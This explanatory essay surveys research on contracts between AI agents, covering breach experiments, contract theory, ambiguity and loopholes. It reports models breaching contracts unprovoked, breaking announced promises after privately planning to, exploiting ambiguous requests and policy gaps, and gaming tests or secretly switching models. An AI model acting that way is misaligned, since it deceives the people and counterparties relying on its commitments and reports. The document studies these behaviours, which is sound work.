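How the job is described seems to matter more. Sajja and Zimmermann took one of the harshest environments and presented the same game as a contract for AI hosting, with every sum multiplied by 1,000. Across both roles and all opponents, Claude's rate of unprovoked breach rose from 32% to 57% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 58% to 70%, while Gemini's barely changed.

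The models were better at protecting themselves. As customers facing a caterer that never cooked, they stopped paying in at least 89.5% of the games where they had the chance. As caterers, they always stopped delivering to a customer that never paid, although Claude lost 19.6 on average before it stopped, about as much as its starting cash in the poorer environments. Retaliation can deter an early breach, but Sajja and Zimmermann point out that it does little to deter a late one, because the caterer has nothing left to withhold after delivering the food.

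### Asking agents to keep the contract

Two additions to the prompt cut breach rates sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1%. One told the agents to avoid breaking the contract unilaterally and to plan ahead so that they wouldn't have to. The other told them that they were in a repeated game and might lose future contracts, although each agent still played only once. Telling agents only to plan ahead had no significant effect, so the first addition probably worked mainly because it told them to avoid breaking the contract.

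The models earned less when they kept the contract. With both additions, the customers' utility fell towards that of the reference player, as one would expect if their earlier advantage came from not paying. The caterers' utility ended up well below the reference player's. An honest caterer still has to manage its stock, and the models did this worse than a computed plan.

Prompting an agent to comply also gives the other party little assurance, because each company writes its own agent's prompt and the other side can't read it. GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 22 per game by breaching as a customer, so its operator has a reason to leave the instruction out.

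### Reading the breach rates

The main prompts told the models to maximise their own utility or profit, and nothing punished a breach. Withholding the last payment is the best move under those instructions, and GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always did it. It is harder to explain why Claude Opus 5, as a customer, committed no unprovoked breach in 73% of its games. Because of these instructions, the rates don't show how often the models would cheat under a neutral prompt. But the prompt is plausible, since a company that sends an agent to buy supplies may well tell it to get the best deal it can.

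A more serious problem is that the agents in the performance stage had not negotiated anything. Each started with a finished contract and no memory of promising to keep it. Sajja and Zimmermann argue that it can be rational to keep a contract even in a single game, because a party that foresees a breach will refuse to sign. That argument gives an agent that enters after the signing no reason to comply. Agents that first had to win their partner's agreement might comply more often, or they might only make better promises.

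The agents also could not renegotiate, so a caterer that was losing money could only carry on or quit. Nobody had to prove a breach, because a program read the payments and deliveries from the simulator and counted every shortfall that no clause allowed, whatever its cause.

An adjudicator who could order payment would probably change the customer's behavior more than the caterer's. Payment and delivery records are enough to show that a customer kept the last $6. The adjudicator would need the caterer's orders, receipts and stock, all held by the caterer, to tell Claude's deliberate breach from Gemini's bad planning, or either of them from a run of rotten tomatoes.

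### Broken promises in other games

Other experiments from 2026 also found many broken promises, but the rates and even the ranking of the models vary by game. In the tile game of *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, which shares an author with ContractSim, players can make non-binding promises to pay for each other's steps. They failed to honour 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen 3 model. The count includes players that had run out of the right chips. When the players could also sign a contract that a program carried out, their joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

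*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games. Each model was told which action it had publicly announced and what the others had announced, then chose what to do. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, but many of those departures hurt nobody. Where a model could gain at the group's expense, it did so 38.4% of the time. The experimenters had assigned the announcements, so the models had not chosen the promises they broke. The small Qwen 3 model that was the least reliable in the tile game had the lowest rate here, at 29%.

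Shi and colleagues found little sign in most models' written reasoning that the models had noticed they were breaking a promise, whereas ContractSim's customers mostly breached knowingly. The set-ups may partly explain this difference. In the one-shot games, the models had to give a move and a brief explanation, while in ContractSim they had a full contract and a high reasoning setting.

The best evidence of cooperation without enforcement comes from *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), in which groups of identical models decided how much to put into a common pool. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini cooperated 96% to 100% of the time, Grok 16% and Qwen never. But the agents in this part of the experiment couldn't communicate, so they couldn't make promises to each other, and a model may well treat copies of itself better than a stranger's agent.

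*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second experiment by much the same team as *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, had three models write a private plan before each public announcement over ten rounds. In the conditions with the most deception, the models' private plans already included breaking the announcement in more than 90% of the cases where they broke it. Yet the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another. Some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as cheap talk, and the resulting gap in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

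## Choosing what to pay for: actions, outcomes or measures of them

An adjudicator needs a basis for ordering a payment. In the data-cleaning contract, the buyer could pay for an action (working carefully), an outcome (customer records it can rely on) or a measure (such as the acceptance test).

Paying for the act is cheapest if someone can prove it. The buyer pays 10 for careful work and nothing for careless work, and a careful supplier loses nothing when a batch fails through bad luck. But the buyer here can't observe care, and the inputs that are easy to meter are poor substitutes for it. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, note that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually charge by subscription or by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes. Sreenivas and Larson point out in *Contracting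 for LLM Delegation* (2026) that an agent paid by the token has reason to be wordy, to overthink easy problems and to switch to a cheaper model without telling the buyer.

Paying for the result leaves the method to the supplier, which probably knows more about cleaning data than the buyer. But results tend to arrive late and depend on more than the supplier's work. The buyer finds out which addresses were wrong when its letters come back, and its sales depend on its own marketing as well as the data. A test is quick and its result is easy to prove, but a supplier paid by test result will work to pass the test rather than to clean the data well.

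### What a hidden action costs the buyer

Suppose for now that a pass is all the buyer wants. It pays *b* for a pass and *f* for a fail. As with the earlier transfer for a failed test, the extra 40 percentage points of passing must cover the 10 that care costs:

*0.4 × (b − f) ≥ 10*, or *b − f ≥ 25*.

Under limited liability, a cap on how much a party can be made to pay, the supplier may owe nothing when a batch fails. The cheapest contract then sets *f* = 0 and *b* = 10/(0.9 − 0.5) = 25. The buyer expects to pay 0.9 × 25 = 22.5, which is 12.5 more than the care costs. If the adjudicator could verify care, the buyer would save that 12.5. The supplier keeps it because a careless supplier would still pass half the time and collect 12.5 on average, so careful work has to earn at least as much after the cost of care.

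The extra cost can also stop the buyer from asking for care. Suppose a passing batch is worth *V* more to the buyer than a failing one. With no bonus, the buyer pays nothing, gets careless work and expects a gain of 0.5*V*. With the bonus, it expects 0.9*V* − 22.5, which is higher only if *V* is above 56.25. Care is worth its cost when *V* is at least 25, so when *V* is between 25 and 56.25, the buyer chooses careless work even though care would increase the two sides' combined gain.

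The problem disappears if the supplier can pay a fine. The buyer could pay 12.5 for a pass and charge 12.5 for a fail. The difference is still 25, but a careful supplier now expects to earn 0.9 × 12.5 − 0.1 × 12.5 = 10, exactly its cost. But it would still be fined for one careful batch in ten on average, and a supplier that has little money or dislikes risk may not accept that.

The same calculation works for any number of actions and outcomes. The buyer finds, for each action, the cheapest set of non-negative payments that makes it the supplier's best choice, then picks the action that leaves the buyer with the most. Finding each set of payments is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. With only two actions, as Dütting and colleagues explain, the best contract pays only for the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio, which is the outcome's probability under the action the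 buyer wants divided by its probability under the other action. If the ratio is *L* and care costs *c*, the expected payment is *c × L/(L − 1)*. For a pass, *L* = 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which gives 22.5 again.

### Which signals belong in the contract

The buyer can lower its bill by getting a more informative test. Suppose the test program also reports whether a passing batch triggered any warnings:

| Test result | Careful work | Careless work | Likelihood ratio |
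|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 10% | 50% | 0.2 |
| Pass with warnings | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| Pass without warnings | 50% | 10% | 5 |

The buyer now pays 25 only for a pass without warnings. Care still raises the chance of payment by 40 percentage points, so the supplier still works carefully, but the expected payment falls from 22.5 to 12.5. The warnings belong in the contract because they are evidence of how carefully the supplier worked, even if the buyer doesn't mind them.

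This is the informativeness principle from Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979). If the contract already uses a result *x*, a further signal *y* is worth adding when it carries information about the action *a* that *x* does not. The signal is useless if the joint probability factors as *p(x, y | a) = g(x, y) × h(x | a)*, because *y* then does not depend on the action once *x* is known. Any informative signal helps in Holmström's model, where the agent dislikes risk, but in the simpler model above, with a risk-neutral supplier and two actions, a signal helps only if it raises the highest likelihood ratio.

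A signal can qualify even if the supplier has no influence over it. For example, a score for the raw file's corruption is not evidence of care by itself, but it helps to interpret a failure, because failing on a clean file is much stronger evidence of carelessness than failing on a hopelessly corrupt one.

A contract can also pay for progress reports. Zhang and Fang (2026), in *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design*, describe a teacher who gains 5 if a student finishes a program. Early effort costs the student 1.8 and gives a 90% chance of passing a midterm presentation, after which success is certain. A student who makes no early effort fails the presentation, and then has only a 10% chance of success without costly extra work. If the teacher pays only for the finished program, the lowest reward that gets the student to make the early effort is about 2.22, and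 the teacher keeps about 2.53 on average. If the teacher instead pays 2 for passing the presentation and 0.1 for finishing the program, the average rises to 2.66. Zhang and Fang show that paying halfway helps when the intermediate state reveals what the agent did earlier. It does not help when the state only shows how likely the project is to succeed, though a right to cancel the project may still be useful in that case.

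Contracts fitted this closely to the odds are fragile. If careless suppliers find a way to avoid warnings 20% of the time instead of 10%, the bonus of 25 no longer makes care worthwhile. Dütting and colleagues warn that optimal contracts need exact knowledge of costs and probabilities, and that they sometimes even pay less for a better result. A linear contract is cruder, giving the agent a fixed share of whatever the principal (the party that pays) gains. In their running example, it leaves the principal with 3 instead of the 3.5 from the optimal contract. But if the principal knows only some of the actions open to the agent, as is usually the case when a buyer hires an unfamiliar AI agent, a linear contract gives the best guaranteed payoff under a broad range of assumptions.

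If only the cost is uncertain, the buyer can plan for the worst case. If care might cost the data-cleaning supplier up to 15, the bonus has to be 15/0.4 = 37.5. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (2024) proves that the best contracts of this kind come from statistical tests of whether the agent took the intended action.

### Work that the test does not measure

So far we have assumed that the buyer only wants the data to pass the acceptance test. Suppose instead that the buyer also wants correct addresses, but the test checks for duplicates and broken dates and cannot detect wrong addresses. A supplier offered a bonus of 25 for passing will remove the duplicates, repair the dates and fill in the addresses with guesses.

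A stronger incentive can make the whole job worse. Suppose the supplier has 100 minutes of computing time for each batch, which cost it the same however it uses them. Spending *m* minutes on either the tested work or the untested addresses is worth 10√*m* to the buyer. For a flat fee, the supplier has no reason to favour either job, so it may as well follow the buyer's instruction to split the time equally. Each half is then worth about 71, or 141 in total. With a bonus for the test score, the supplier spends all 100 minutes on the tested work. The score improves, but the total value to the buyer falls by 41, to 100.

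Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). If tasks compete for the same attention, rewarding one draws attention away from the others. The buyer may therefore do better with a weak bonus or none, even though it can measure part of the work well. It can also give the tasks to different agents, so that the measurable work doesn't compete with the rest. AI agents make this easier, since hiring a second one for the addresses costs little. The flat fee works in this example because the supplier's time costs the same either way, but it would produce careless work in the original contract, where care costs 10.

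The economist George Baker studied a related problem, in which the agent can raise the measure without doing anything useful. Suppose the supplier puts effort *a₁* into honest cleaning and *a₂* into tuning the output to the test. The buyer gets *V = a₁*, the score is *P = a₁ + 2a₂*, and the supplier's cost is *(a₁² + a₂²)/2*. If the buyer pays *b* per point of score, the supplier chooses *a₁ = b* and *a₂ = 2b*. The total gain, *V* minus the supplier's cost, is *b − 2.5b²*, which reaches its maximum of 0.1 at *b* = 0.2. If tuning were impossible, the best bonus would be 1 and the gain 0.5. A bonus of 1 when tuning is possible would produce a loss of 1.5.

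Incentives depend on how much of the effort that raises the score also raises the value, and in this example most of it doesn't. The score is still always exactly five times the value, whatever the bonus, so a buyer who checked past data would find a perfect correlation and might wrongly conclude that the test is an excellent measure.

### Hidden actions in reinforcement learning

The contracts in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* pay for outcomes, unlike the game contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues. Both papers use the principal-agent Markov decision process, which repeats the bonus problem at every step of a game. The principal sees the current state and offers a payment for each possible outcome. The agent sees the offer and chooses an action, which has a cost to the agent and determines the odds of each outcome. The principal pays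 according to the outcome, and the game moves to its next state.

The two papers differ in how well the principal can observe the action. In *Contractual Reinforcement Learning*, the outcome is the next state, and the principal sees the action only after paying. The payment therefore does not depend on the action, but the principal can still use the action to learn which contracts work.

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* finds the contracts by alternately computing the agent's best response to the current contracts and the principal's best contracts given how the agent responds. In a game of *T* steps, this reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most *T* + 1 rounds. The last step settles first because nothing follows it, and the earlier steps then settle in reverse order.

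The principal came within 1–2% of its best possible payoff on randomly generated games when it used learned approximations instead of exact calculation. The paper's larger experiment was the Coin Game, in which two agents collect coins on a grid and each gains more from coins of its own colour. Payments of about 30% of the agents' total reward were enough to bring them close to full cooperation. However, this version had no hidden actions, and payments depended on what both agents did, so the result doesn't show that the method works with hidden actions at that scale.

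The principal gets a weaker guarantee when it has to learn the agent's costs. *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* measures regret, the principal's total shortfall against the best contract over *T* rounds. In the single-step version with a hidden action, the guaranteed limit on regret grows like *T*^(1/2) if the principal knows the agent's costs and *T*^(2/3) if it doesn't. Ignoring constants, those limits are 1,000 and 10,000 after a million rounds.

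### Using the next job as a reward

An agent that looks ahead also cares about future contracts, and the principal can exploit this. Suppose the supplier will clean two batches, and a pass is worth 100 more to the buyer than a fail. A bonus of 25 for each pass leaves the buyer with an expected 90 − 22.5 = 67.5 per batch, or 135 in total.

The buyer could instead commit in advance to offer no bonus on the second batch if the first one fails. The supplier expects to keep 12.5 from the second bonus, so it would lose that too if the first batch failed. A first bonus of 12.5 is now enough, since 0.4 × (12.5 + 12.5) = 10. This saves the buyer 11.25 on average. A careful first batch still fails one time in ten, and the buyer then gets careless work on the second, worth 50 instead of 67.5. That loses the buyer 1.75 on average, so its total rises to 144.5.

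The threat works only if the buyer can commit to it in advance. After a failed first batch, the buyer would rather offer the bonus and earn 67.5 than carry out the threat and earn 50. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats, so the methods in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* would reach only 135.

Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* that the best contracts for a principal that can commit may have to depend on history. In the example, one batch remains whether the first passed or failed, so a contract based only on the current state would have to offer the same terms in both cases. They also proved that finding the best contract without memory is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general, even approximately. Contracts with memory are easier to compute. The principal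 only needs to keep track of one number, the amount the agent can expect to earn from then on.

Later work relaxed other assumptions. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) trained a principal to offer linear contracts to several agents with hidden actions. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the agent's beliefs about how actions lead to outcomes differ from the principal's, and the principal must infer the agent's beliefs. In the data-cleaning example, a supplier that believes care raises its chance of a pass by only 30 percentage points needs a bonus of 33.3, whatever the true figure is.

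### When the supplier chooses its own model

The supplier's care has been a single choice up to now. An AI supplier also decides which language model does the work, and the buyer usually can't see that either. In Sreenivas and Larson's model, the agent secretly picks both a model and a number of tokens, *x*. The share of tasks it gets right is

*q(x) = M × (1 − e^(−kx))*,

where *M* is the model's ceiling and *k* is how quickly it gets there. Extra tokens therefore help less and less. The agent receives a share *α* of the value of its output and pays for the tokens itself. If a token costs *c*, it uses a given model only if *α* exceeds *τ = c/(Mk)*, and it then buys *(1/k) × ln(α/τ)* tokens.

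As the share rises, the agent buys more tokens, and at some threshold it may switch to the better model. Sreenivas and Larson fitted the curves to real models, including two small Llama models on mathematics problems. The smaller model's accuracy is capped at 50% and the larger's at 82%, but they priced the larger at four times as much per token. The agent is predicted to switch at a share of 36.7%, where accuracy on the fitted curves jumps from about 47% to 70%.

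If the agent had only the larger model, the buyer would do best to offer a share of about 23%. But an agent with both models would use the small one at that share, so the buyer does best to pay the full 36.7%. This leaves the buyer with value equivalent to about 45 points of accuracy, compared with 49 if it could insist on the larger model. The buyer loses those four or so points because it can't see which model the agent uses.

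Some agents never switch. A small DeepSeek model has a ceiling of 75%, compared with 50% for the smaller Llama, but it uses so many tokens before it gets anything right that no share makes it worthwhile. In other pairings, the more expensive model is the better choice at every share high enough to pay for any work.

A simple learning algorithm in the agent's place mostly switched within 10–15% of the predicted threshold. When Sreenivas and Larson had larger language models make the choice, these moved to the better model as the share rose but spent fewer tokens than they should have. The thresholds themselves depend on prices that the experimenters mostly chose so that a switch would occur. The tasks also had known answers, so the buyer could measure quality exactly. (A fixed cost of checking would not change the best share unless it made the whole job not worth commissioning.)

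### Budgets and success criteria as terms

Some contracts for AI agents set limits on the work instead of paying for performance. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) defines a contract as having seven parts: inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource budgets, a time limit, success criteria, and conditions that end the job. The budgets cover tokens, calls to outside services, web searches and money, all of which a program can count. An active contract ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated.

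An agent can overrun its token limit even when a program is counting, because the program gets the count for each call only after the call has finished. In one test, the monitor halted an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens after it had used 56,000.

On 70 programming problems, agents under contract used 90% fewer tokens than agents without one. They solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% for the other agents, a difference that was not statistically significant. A test of this size could easily miss a real drop of a few points, so the agents under contract may have used fewer tokens partly at the expense of quality. They also had at most three rounds of revision, while the others had six, and they could see their remaining budget as they worked.

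A token budget protects well against an agent stuck in a loop, but it is a poor measure of care, because a supplier that runs a quick script stays comfortably within it. The contract has to require care through its success criteria. Ye and Tan give each criterion a weight, and the contract is fulfilled once the weights of the criteria met add up to a threshold. If the buyer gives duplicates and dates a weight of 0.4 each, gives addresses 0.2, and sets the threshold at 0.8, the supplier can fulfil the contract without repairing any addresses.

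### Deciding how much to make provable

The buyer partly controls what it can prove. It can pay for a better test, require the supplier to keep certain records, or define several grades of work. *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) treats these choices as part of writing the contract.

In this model, each action leaves a set of possible evidence. The principal can prove a breach by showing evidence that the promised action could not have produced, and the agent then pays a large fine. Without such proof, the agent is treated as innocent. Telling actions apart has both front-end and back-end costs. Front-end costs come before the work and include foreseeing what might happen and drafting terms that separate one level of performance from another. Back-end costs come afterwards, when the principal has to prove what the agent did.

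If there are any front-end costs, however small, the best contract recognises only a finite number of performance levels. Suppose a new level is added halfway between two neighbouring ones. When the gap between those two is small, halving it cuts the new level's benefit to about an eighth but its cost only to about a quarter, so once the gap is narrow enough, the new level costs more than it is worth.

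Back-end costs don't have this effect. If they are the only costs, the best contract can still distinguish every level of performance. In Corrao and colleagues' procurement example, back-end costs reduce the effort the purchaser asks for but not the number of levels. Raising the value of effort to the purchaser doesn't change the number either, which may help explain why billion-dollar contracts still require "best efforts".

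With one set of numbers, the purchaser in this example offers four levels of effort: none, one third, two thirds and full. A contractor that promised two thirds would earn nothing extra for doing more, so it does only what it promised. Cutting the front-end cost to a tenth would raise the number of levels to 27 or 28.

Rinehart (2025) applies the result to AI in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, arguing that contracts should become more detailed if language models make drafting almost free. But Rinehart doubts that logs or a model's explanations would satisfy a court. The prediction of more detailed contracts seems right as far as drafting goes, but front-end costs also include arranging in advance for evidence that separates one level from the next. Corrao and colleagues assume that such evidence is always available at some finite price.

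## Writing terms that both agents read the same way

Once the buyer and the supplier have settled what to pay for, they still have to write it down, and each can sign the same sentence with a different job in mind. Three lines from a first draft of the data-cleaning contract go wrong in different ways:

- *"Remove duplicate records."* The buyer wants one record per customer. The supplier plans to delete only records that match in every field, so "J. Smith" and "John Smith" at the same address both stay. This is ambiguity: the term has several readings, each of them definite.
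- *"Fill in missing addresses with reasonable care."* Both agents know roughly what care means, but they may disagree about whether copying a three-year-old address counts. This is vagueness: the term has one meaning with an unclear border.
- *"Repair every broken date."* One record gives a birthday as 31 February, and nobody can recover the true date from the file. The contract is silent on whether to leave the field blank or estimate.

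*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) also distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness. "Harmful" is ambiguous because the harm could be physical, emotional or reputational, while "tall" is vague because no exact height separates tall people from everyone else. A term can be both. Even if the agents agree that "duplicate" means a second record for the same customer, they can still disagree about whether J. Smith and John Smith are the same person.

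Defining a term usually resolves ambiguity. A vague term needs either a threshold or someone to judge borderline cases. A contract's silence on an issue is the hardest problem to spot while drafting, because there is no unclear wording to question.

### What is chicken?

In 1957 a Swiss company, Frigaliment, ordered frozen chicken in two sizes from a New York exporter, B.N.S. International Sales. For the larger size, B.N.S. shipped stewing chickens, which are older and tougher. Frigaliment sued, arguing that "chicken" meant a young bird fit for broiling or frying. Judge Henry Friendly, who decided the case in 1960, found the word ambiguous and looked for other evidence of its meaning.

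Witnesses from the poultry trade disagreed about what "chicken" usually meant. The contract called for government-inspected birds, and the government's regulations listed stewing chickens as a class of chicken. The price also supported this broader meaning. Frigaliment had agreed to pay 33 cents a pound for the larger birds when broilers of that size cost 35 to 37 cents, so B.N.S. would have lost money by supplying broilers. Friendly ruled that Frigaliment, as the party suing, had to show that the contract used the narrower sense, and had failed to do so.

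The court used the rest of the deal as evidence, and the burden of proof to decide the case when that evidence was inconclusive, without settling what "chicken" means in general. An adjudicator could treat "duplicate" similarly. If matching customers by name costs far more than the supplier's fee, the supplier's reading is more plausible. But two AI agents trading for the first time may have no customs or past dealings to refer to. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) list the chicken case among deals where a language model that reads only the text could go wrong because it misses the social context.

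### Rules and standards

The agents could replace "reasonable care" with a rule, such as "98% of the addresses filled in must match the postal register". A rule is set before anyone acts, while a standard like reasonable care leaves the adjudicator to work out afterwards what the parties had to do. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argues that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to follow and apply, so rules are worth writing for situations that come up often.

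Suppose the address rule costs 40 to draft and saves 8 per dispute, and one batch in ten leads to a dispute. The rule then saves 0.8 per batch on average, so it recovers its drafting cost after 50 batches. If a language model can draft the rule for 4, that takes only five batches.

This calculation assumes the rule is good. If the postal register is missing a new housing estate, a supplier that finds the right address there fails the test. A supplier can also pass by copying a registered address where the customer no longer lives.

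Robert Scott and George Triantis describe the same trade-off for contracts in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006). Precision adds to the front-end costs that Corrao and colleagues describe, and vagueness adds to the back-end costs. The parties pay the back-end costs only if a dispute occurs, and the court then has to consider only the situation that arose. Scott and Triantis also point out that parties can combine the two, using precise terms to limit how broadly a court can interpret a vague one.

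An agent may have good reasons to leave a term vague. A supplier can use an exact list of forbidden shortcuts to work out which ones are still allowed, whereas "reasonable care" also covers shortcuts that nobody thought of and adapts when circumstances change. But a vague term works only if the adjudicator can recognise careless work and has a reason to look closely.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) found no stable link between a proposal's ambiguity and its support across opposing groups in four online public consultations. This result does not support the more political argument that vague wording helps people agree by postponing their disputes. In data from a British experiment on finding common ground, more ambiguous statements received fewer "strongly agree" ratings and hardly any extra support from opponents. Both findings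 come from members of the public rating policy statements, so a company that needs a contract signed quickly may still find vague wording useful.

### What models do with a loophole

A supplier agent may notice a reading of a term that the buyer didn't intend, and use it. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models a stock of objects and told them to keep as many as possible while complying with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some". Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. In a separate multiple-choice test, it always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one. Its behaviour hardly depended on the price of the objects or on whether it had 10 or 10,000.

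Choi and colleagues also tested rules of the form "A and B or C". Such a clause might let the supplier skip any record that is "old and incomplete or a duplicate". The supplier can skip a recent duplicate if "old and incomplete" belong together, but not if every skipped record must be old. The experiment used tax rules and a card game, and reversed which grouping was more favorable in half the examples, so a model that always grouped the words the same way would gain nothing on average. The larger models tended to pick the more favorable grouping, though even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did so most often, was far from consistent. The tax results are harder to interpret because many models judged that the government would prefer them to pay less.

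These models are old, and the prompts gave them an explicit reason to misread the request. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) tested GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. The models had written policies to follow and no conflicting goal. Cao checked each clause for gaps and found 15 in the airline's policy and two in the shop's. For example, the airline bans changes to basic-economy flights but lets passengers upgrade to a better cabin. Its policy doesn't specify whether a passenger can upgrade first and then change the flight.

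Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on such gaps. GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of its attempts at those tasks and 64.5% of its attempts at the others. The other two models dropped by only about five percentage points. All three were less consistent across attempts on the seven tasks. Success means matching the one answer that the benchmark accepts, so many of the failures were reasonable readings of the policy. Seven tasks are also too few to rule out that some were harder for other reasons.

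Neither gap in the shop's policy made any difference, because the shop's software refused further changes once an agent had modified an order. Two trading agents could close some gaps the same way, for instance with a delivery system that accepts only one version of each batch. The benchmark's maintainers later revised all seven airline tasks but left the airline policy unchanged, and they gave the upgrade question opposite answers in two of the tasks. Settling contract disputes one at a time can likewise leave an unclear clause in place to cause another dispute.

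### Finding disagreements before signing

A disagreement about what a term means wastes less effort if the agents find it before they start work. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations that end with the participants seeming to agree but having different things in mind. In its example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn Torch, meaning an old codebase in Lua, and the engineer spends a week on PyTorch.

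In their method, a model reads the conversation and writes multiple-choice questions, which the participants answer separately. If two participants choose different answers, they have a disagreement that the conversation didn't reveal. For the data-cleaning contract, a question could be: "J. Smith and John Smith share an address. How many records should remain?" The buyer would answer one and the supplier two.

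Liu and colleagues planted hidden disagreements in 300 synthetic test conversations and had models write questions to uncover them. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of questions that uncover a planted disagreement with the share of disagreements found. GPT-5.4, the best general model, scored 49.5% with this method and 32.2% when asked to list the disagreements directly. A small model trained for the task scored 51.8%. When GPT-5.4 also saw the participants' private goals and assumptions, its score rose to 82%. Each trading agent should therefore write some of the questions itself, since it has access to its own goals and assumptions.

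Only 24% of the disagreements planted in the synthetic conversations concerned the meaning of a term. The rest concerned matters such as scope, procedure and criteria for success, which a glossary would miss. In 18 real meetings with 43 participants, the trained model found an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed they had not voiced. When teams of AI agents had to pool what they knew, the model raised their success rate from 24.6% to 35.4%.

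These participants all wanted to understand each other, but a supplier that hopes to profit from a gap could give the answer the buyer wants to hear and later perform as it pleases. The agents can guard against this by writing the agreed answers into the contract, so that a false answer binds the agent that gave it.

Dong and colleagues offer a way to measure how unclear a clause is. They ask a range of people, or models playing those people, to apply a text to the same set of cases. If *x* is the share who say that the text permits what happened in a case, the disagreement on that case is

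*4x(1 − x)*.

This is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. A 9–1 split scores 0.36. The average over all cases is the text's score, which is useful only for comparing texts on the same cases with the same judges.

Having a model apply a clause is a better test of its clarity than asking the model whether the clause is clear. For 20 university policies on speech, each judged by 30 people, ambiguity scores from simulated judges had a moderate rank correlation of 0.48 with the scores from people. Asking a model to rate each policy's ambiguity directly did much worse. In a set of policies designed to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, the direct ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse order.

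Dong and colleagues also cite a study of actual contracts by Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal. In it, a model scored prediction-market contracts against a checklist for clarity, and the scores predicted which contracts would later lead to a dispute. In a comparison of one disputed and one undisputed contract, the scores would correctly identify the disputed one about three times in four.

### Terms that only look checkable

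Suppose a firm must disclose any material conflict of interest within three business days. A program can compare the dates, but someone has to judge whether the conflict is material. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested whether language models can sort requirements into those a program can check and those that need judgment. Four models labelled 832 requirements, and Rhodes measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

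Kappa was between 0.92 and 0.99 on obvious cases but only 0.20 to 0.50 on requirements from the EU's AI Act and American financial guidance. The labels were also sensitive to wording. Claude Opus changed its label for 33% of borderline requirements after a rewording that kept the meaning, compared with 5% of the controls. Detailed instructions with worked examples made the models agree more often, but where they created new agreement, the shared answer was right only 58% of the time. (The correct answers for this regulatory text came from a model, though the four models disagreed about as much on 53 rules that a person had sorted.)

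The models tended to make the same mistake on the rules of a working credit agent, labelling terms that needed judgment as checkable by a program. They mislabelled between 29% and 71% of these terms, and a newer reasoning model mislabelled 92%. There were only 24 such terms, so the exact rates are uncertain.

One of the credit agent's rules forbids it to mark a customer's consent as logged unless the customer has explicitly consented. The agent fills in that database field itself, so reading the field can't confirm that the customer consented. A data-cleaning clause that requires the supplier to set "sources checked" to "true" has the same weakness, because a program can read the entry correctly even if the supplier never checked the sources.

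### Language models as interpreters

The agents could let a language model settle whatever the contract's wording leaves open, but its ruling could depend on how somebody phrases the question. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes and asked about each in nine ways, for example by reversing the order of "yes or no" or asking whether the model disagreed that the customer was covered. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict for all nine wordings. A party could exploit this by trying different prompts until one gives the verdict it wants.

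Most of these models were small or had little training beyond predicting text, and one of the nine questions has a double negative that confuses people too. GPT-4, the strongest of them, gave the same verdict for at least seven wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) found that older models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. Three of them did so on 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of 500 legal questions.

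The stability of a model's verdict seems to depend heavily on how contested the dispute is. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi (not the Choi of the loophole experiment) reworded each of five disputes 2,000 times. Arbel and Hoffman, who favour using models as evidence in court, recalculated the results for GPT-4.1. In two disputes, its verdict changed in at most 3% of the rewordings, but in two others its verdicts split almost evenly. A model may therefore be least stable in the disputes where the agents most need an interpreter.

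Arbel and Hoffman tested how models handle disputes that a contract doesn't address. They withheld one clause from each of three real contracts, described a dispute that the clause would have settled, and asked models, lawyers and lay people to choose the outcome from four options. Six models chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 59% for lawyers and 55% for lay people. On 119 other commercial contracts, the models scored 87%.

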